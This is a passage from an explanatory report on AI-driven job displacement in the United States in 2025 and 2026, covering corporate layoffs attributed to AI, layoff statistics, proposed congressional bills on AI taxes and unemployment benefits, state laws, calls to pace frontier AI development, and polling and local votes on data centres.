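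By early December the October guidelines were only six weeks old, too recent to have had a measurable effect on layoffs. Their effect will depend largely on whether provinces turn them into detailed rules, for example by naming the industries that need protection or by requiring and funding a buffer period. If officials delayed a profitable AI project because of its job-risk assessment, that would also be strong evidence that the guidelines can slow AI adoption. The guidelines require a special survey of how AI is creating and replacing jobs, but they do not require the government to publish the results.

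## The United States in 2025 and 2026: company layoffs, proposed laws and calls to slow down

China's government has at least told officials to be cautious about AI in labour-intensive industries. The US federal government has not, so individual employers mostly determine how quickly AI displaces American workers. Some executives warn about job losses while cutting jobs themselves.

### What large employers have done

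In February 2026 Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, wrote to staff that AI tools allowed a much smaller team to do more. He said he had considered making the cuts gradually over months or years, but thought repeated rounds of layoffs would damage morale and trust. People who lost their jobs got 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service.

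AI was probably not the only reason for the cut. Block grew from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to about 13,000 four years later, and Dorsey has admitted it hired too many people during the pandemic. He predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. In November, Goldman Sachs's economists still saw no wave of AI layoffs.

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had reduced its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents now handled many customers' questions. Not all of the roughly 4,000 job cuts were layoffs, since Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of support staff to other jobs and stopped replacing support engineers who left. Salesforce also sells these AI agents, which gives Benioff a reason to exaggerate how much work they do.

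JPMorgan, whose chief executive, Jamie Dimon, urged a phased transition at Davos, employed about 318,500 people at the end of 2025, almost the same as a year earlier. Its operations staff shrank by about 4%, while its client-facing staff grew by about as much. These figures are consistent with Dimon's talk of redeployment, but they don't show whether people moved from operations to client-facing jobs. Redeployment is easier for a bank whose business is growing.

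A few companies have gone back to hiring. Klarna, a Swedish payments company with many American customers, stopped recruiting in 2023 and shrank through attrition while its chatbot took over support work. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting human support agents again. IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, partly because a company that stops training juniors will later run short of experienced staff. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring by skill, similarly warned senators in July that a company that automates the demanding parts of its jobs may cut off its own supply of future managers, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

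Neither company presented its hiring as a way to prevent unrest. Free-riding is also less of a problem here, because a firm that keeps good support staff or trains future managers gets most of the benefit itself, even if rivals poach some of the trainees. But these reasons for keeping or hiring people last only as long as people do the work better than machines, or the firm still expects to need senior staff.

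### Layoffs attributed to AI

American employers attributed 20,992 announced job cuts to AI in November 2026, more than sixteen times October's figure. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 such cuts in the first eleven months of the year. That is 21% of all announced cuts, and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

One company may account for much of the November jump. That month, the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 16,807 November cuts in consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. If most of these cuts are Procter & Gamble's, much of the month's total comes from a single plan spread over about four years. The plan might not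 require many layoffs. If 7% of a workforce retires or resigns each year and the company replaces nobody, the workforce shrinks by a quarter in four years.

Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% from 2025, to 692,510, but this is poor evidence that AI is harmless. By Blumenfeld's figures, government, retail and warehousing account for about 415,000 of the 478,000 decrease. Technology cuts rose by 16%. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), consumer-goods makers and insurers were also citing AI in November, and Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said they were tying it to long-term plans.

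Companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. An executive who cites AI appears to be modernising rather than admitting to weak sales or past over-hiring. Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* cites projections that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle will together spend more than $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than their operations bring in. If one of them dismisses recruiters to help pay for data centres, AI spending has caused the layoffs even though AI is not doing the recruiters' work.

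Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that report a mass layoff to tick a box if automation contributed. Bloomberg reported that none of about 160 companies had ticked it in nearly a year, even though they included Amazon and Goldman Sachs. Either AI had played little part in these layoffs or the companies were unwilling to confirm its role on a government form. The responses therefore reveal little about displacement, but they do show how much a company's stated reason for layoffs can depend on the audience.

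A more useful test is whether a company can identify the work that AI has taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast recommend that employers do this when they cite AI as a reason for cuts. Salesforce passes more easily than Block because it named the customer conversations its agents handle, while Dorsey's claim that a smaller team could do more applied to almost everyone at Block.

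### Casar's tax on AI companies

In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act with two colleagues. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes, and AI companies often charge by the token. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

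Suppose a company earns $10 billion from AI services but supplies tokens worth $20 billion, because it bundles many of them cheaply with other products. A 3% tax on its revenue would be $300 million and a 2% tax on the tokens' value would be $400 million, so it would owe the larger amount, $400 million. Using two measures makes it harder for companies to avoid the tax by underpricing AI.

The money would pay for a new agency, the Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in house building, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) also argues that the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax break companies get when they automate.

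The tax would be a very weak brake, though. In the earlier example of five competing firms, a worker's wage was 1 and AI did the same task for 0.3. If AI companies passed on all of a 3% tax, the AI would cost 0.309, and the employer would still save 0.691 per task instead of 0.7. The tax that reduced automation to the firms' joint optimum was 0.28 per task, about thirty times the 0.009 added here. Casar's tax would also be smaller than the payroll tax an employer saves by replacing a worker with AI. American employers pay 7.65% on most wages, or about 0.077 in this example. His bill is therefore mainly a buffer, although it offers people jobs rather than cash.

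Because the rate is tied to unemployment, nobody has to prove why a particular person lost a job, and the share of AI revenue collected rises when more people need help. But unemployment was only 4% in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). About 1.7 million more people would have to be unemployed before it reached 5%, and AI could eliminate many of the jobs in several occupations without that happening. People who stop looking for work would not raise the unemployment figure, as with the former British miners who moved onto sickness benefits.

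In These Times says a collapse in AI investment is more likely than the growth investors expect. Such a collapse could cause a recession, and a tax on AI companies might then raise less money just as unemployment was rising and the government needed it most.

### Wyden's benefits and Kelly's fund

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft bill in October 2026 to strengthen unemployment insurance. States now run their own systems and mostly pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. Under Wyden's bill, people could draw benefits for 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The bill would also set national minimum standards and create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the ordinary system, such as gig workers.

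An automatic extension would save time in a crisis. After 2008, Congress eventually provided up to 99 weeks of benefits, but it had to keep passing temporary laws. However, the 8.5% threshold is high. Nearly 8 million more people than in November would have to be unemployed to reach it.

Wyden also proposes "Transition Wages" for people displaced by technology while they retrain. Blake cites one account in which these add up to 26 weeks of support and another in which retraining workers could get income support for up to two years. Like the old aid for workers displaced by imports, this programme would require establishing the cause of each job loss. The jobseeker's allowance could help more of the people AI seems to be affecting so far if it covered graduates looking for a first job, who usually don't qualify for unemployment insurance.

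To pay for worker assistance, Wyden would put an excise tax on data-centre operators and remove some of their tax breaks, including faster write-offs for new equipment. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the tax changes as a separate package, so Congress could pass the assistance without them.

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. It would tax large technology companies to pay for the AI Horizon Fund, a federal trust fund for workers and communities. Supporters' statements in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) describe job training, a stronger safety net and paid work that leads to a qualification. The heads of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers back the bill. Like Wyden's bill, it would help people adjust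 but would not stop employers from replacing them.

### Data-collection bills and what has passed

Republicans and Democrats agree most easily on collecting information. In November 2025 the Democratic senator Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley announced a bill that would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor (Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The next month the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would add questions about AI to federal surveys, improve job forecasts and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

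Employers' answers may be unreliable, as New York's tick box suggests. Layoff reports would also miss people whom companies never hired. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, urged senators to link companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, and to add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Economists could use those records to see which jobs were shrinking without asking employers why.

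*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined six bills from the year to March 2026. The bills concentrate on data and training. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether pilot schemes, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if AI displaced workers suddenly. One bill would repay employers 30% of the cost of training staff to use AI, up to $2,500 a year per employee. That might help some workers keep their jobs, but it would not help those already laid off.

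The main proposals differ a good deal in what they would do:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Likely effect | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Casar (Democrat) | Buffer, with a very weak brake | Introduced August 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Kelly (Democrat) | Buffer and retraining | Introduced September 2026 |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Wyden (Democrat) | Buffer | Draft released October 2026 |
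| AI Workforce Training Act | Gottheimer (Democrat) and Lawler (Republican) | Training for people still in work | Introduced February 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Warner (Democrat) and Hawley (Republican) | Data only | Introduced November 2025 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Banks (Republican) and Hickenlooper (Democrat) | Data and planning | Introduced December 2025, hearing July 2026 |
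| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders (independent) and Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Brake on building AI capacity | Introduced by August 2026 |
| AI for Main Street Act | Alford (Republican) | Help for small businesses that adopt AI | Passed the House January 2026 |

As of early August, the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) dealt with sexual images published without consent. The two workplace bills that had got furthest, the AI for Main Street Act and another that would teach small businesses about AI, had passed the House. They may well be useful, but they encourage adoption instead of slowing it or supporting people who lose their jobs.

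The bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the clearest attempt to slow AI down. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that, among other things, ensured that workers benefited from AI. Existing data centres could keep running, so employers could go on replacing people with the AI already available.

### The White House and the states

President Trump's administration has mostly tried to limit regulation of AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. The Senate had rejected the House's ten-year ban on such laws by 99–1 a few months earlier, so Trump was using executive action to pursue what Congress had refused to do.

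The administration has also cut federal programmes that teach workers new skills, according to Darrell West of Brookings, cited in Garekar (2026), *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*. These cuts leave workers with less help if they lose their jobs. In June Trump was preparing to talk with the leaders of AI companies about government stakes in their businesses. Sanders has proposed going much further, with a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. Public ownership could pay for support, but it would also give the government a financial interest in rapid adoption.

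Some states have protected particular jobs. In August 2025, Illinois passed one law that prohibits companies from offering AI therapy in place of a licensed professional and another that requires a human instructor for community-college courses. Supporters mainly wanted to protect patients and students, but in practice both laws also slow the replacement of workers by AI. People mostly buy these services locally, so Illinois risks little from competition with other states.

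Most state proposals on AI at work are narrower. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall, finds that they mainly restrict how employers use AI to monitor staff or to decide whom to hire and dismiss. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one of these narrower bills in October 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people, but a company could still have replaced a whole department with AI as long as a manager made the decision.

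### Calls to slow AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him.

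In November, Amodei set out proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let a leading company shape the rules to its own advantage.

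These proposals mainly concern dangerous AI, and slowing AI development is different from slowing the use of AI to replace workers. If every AI company stopped training new models, an insurer could still replace 200 claims clerks with a model it can already buy. Most American workplaces do not use AI yet, so existing systems could continue to displace workers for years as more workplaces adopt them.

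Slower development could still give workers some time. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and a 75-day wait delays each one by the full 75 days. The interval would grow to about eight and a half months, so the company would produce almost 30% fewer models over the same period. The real delay would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Jobs that current AI cannot do would last somewhat longer, but the delay would not help a clerk whose work it can already do.

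Anthropic's record shows how hard it is for one company to hold back. It had promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' dangerous abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is the free-riding problem again, and it arose even though the company considered the danger serious. Amodei's later support for a law that would bind everyone and Dimon's willingness to accept a government order on layoffs are consistent with that reasoning.

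A bipartisan bill in Steptoe's tracker would let AI companies agree to delay high-risk models without breaking competition law, but only if their sole purpose is to reduce security risks. It would not cover companies that agreed to delay AI products to protect call-centre jobs.

AI companies have also made proposals about jobs. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. Anthropic has put forward taxes on computing power and a version of trade adjustment aid for people displaced by automation. Neither company answered when Osmonbekov asked whether it supported the tax and public-ownership bills in Congress.

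Both companies have a strong financial interest in displacing workers. In These Times reports that Anthropic's investor documents implied a possible market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on the pay of knowledge workers worldwide. In the most extreme of three scenarios the company published in 2026, nearly one in five knowledge workers would be out of a job by 2030. Anthropic could also earn a lot by helping people work faster, so its plans do not depend entirely on replacing them. But a large tax or a ban on layoffs would threaten its revenue more directly than a 60-day wait.

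Hall doubts that AI companies can design the eventual settlement. He argues that lasting social reforms have come from bargaining between groups with real power, and that displaced workers will see the companies' proposals as an opening offer. He would rather the companies supplied data on how people use AI and helped design support that starts automatically. This seems sensible, since the companies know best which tasks customers give their models.

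### Polls, union contracts and votes on data centres

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, nearly 80% of Americans said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. An earlier University of Pennsylvania survey found that nearly two-thirds, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

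It is less clear that people would vote on the issue. Hall noted in May that AI did not rank among the twenty issues Americans considered most important. In one survey that let people name any issue, at most 1% named AI. He also found that the parties agree less when pollsters ask about specific policies, with Democrats more willing than Republicans to intervene in the economy. A respondent who wants to protect workers may want retraining rather than a tax on AI or a ban on layoffs.

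Hall expects a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points, a threshold he admits is arbitrary, and the public blames AI. That rise would take unemployment from November's 4% to 6%, the rate that economists in a survey he cites expected for 2030 if AI advanced rapidly. He estimates the likely political effect from past elections, in which the president's party lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. High unemployment mostly coincided with a weak economy in those elections, so they are an uncertain guide to a boom in which people lose their jobs.

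Opposition to data centres has had more immediate results. In the November 2026 elections, voters decided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures reported by Cameron. Fear of job losses contributed to the opposition, but residents also objected to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Hall mentions the writer Matthew Yglesias's argument that much of the opposition is to large construction projects nearby, not to AI itself.

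Rejecting a data centre does little to protect jobs in the same town. An employer in Pennsylvania can use AI that runs in Texas, so if the developer builds elsewhere, nothing changes for the employer's clerks. Refusals in many places could make computing scarcer and more expensive. But if the price of AI in the earlier example rose by 20%, from 0.3 to 0.36 of the wage, replacing a worker would still save 0.64 of the wage. Local votes are more likely to delay the next generation of AI than to stop employers from using the current one. Most of that delay would be unplanned, since few of the voters were choosing how quickly jobs should be lost.

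Unions have won some binding limits on employers' use of AI. In May 2026 a NewsGuild arbitration case forced Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools that had produced error-filled reports without editorial review. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wants guarantees against layoffs and pay cuts caused by AI. But only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union.

### Management, preparation or reaction

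The United States is not managing the transition at a national level. Individual employers set its pace, usually for their own business reasons, and no federal measure to slow displacement has become law. Some companies manage job cuts through redeployment, attrition or severance pay, but a worker who leaves Block with five months' pay still has to find a job in a market that nobody has prepared for displaced workers.

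Congress has begun to prepare. A bill already drafted with automatic triggers could become law faster than one started during a crisis, even if Congress rejects it at first. Hall is more pessimistic, arguing that no major American economic policy of the modern era was in place before the disruption it addressed. Unemployment insurance is a partial exception, because Congress created it during the Great Depression and it has been available in every recession since. It would support many people who lose their jobs to AI, though for a limited time and at rates that vary widely between states.

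All unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will then take over the majority. That should help the proposals by Casar, Kelly and Wyden, but Trump could still veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The data-collection bills have a better chance because they already have Republican sponsors, but changing the surveys and gathering the results would take time. If companies began replacing workers quickly in 2027, Congress would probably have to respond before the new figures were available.
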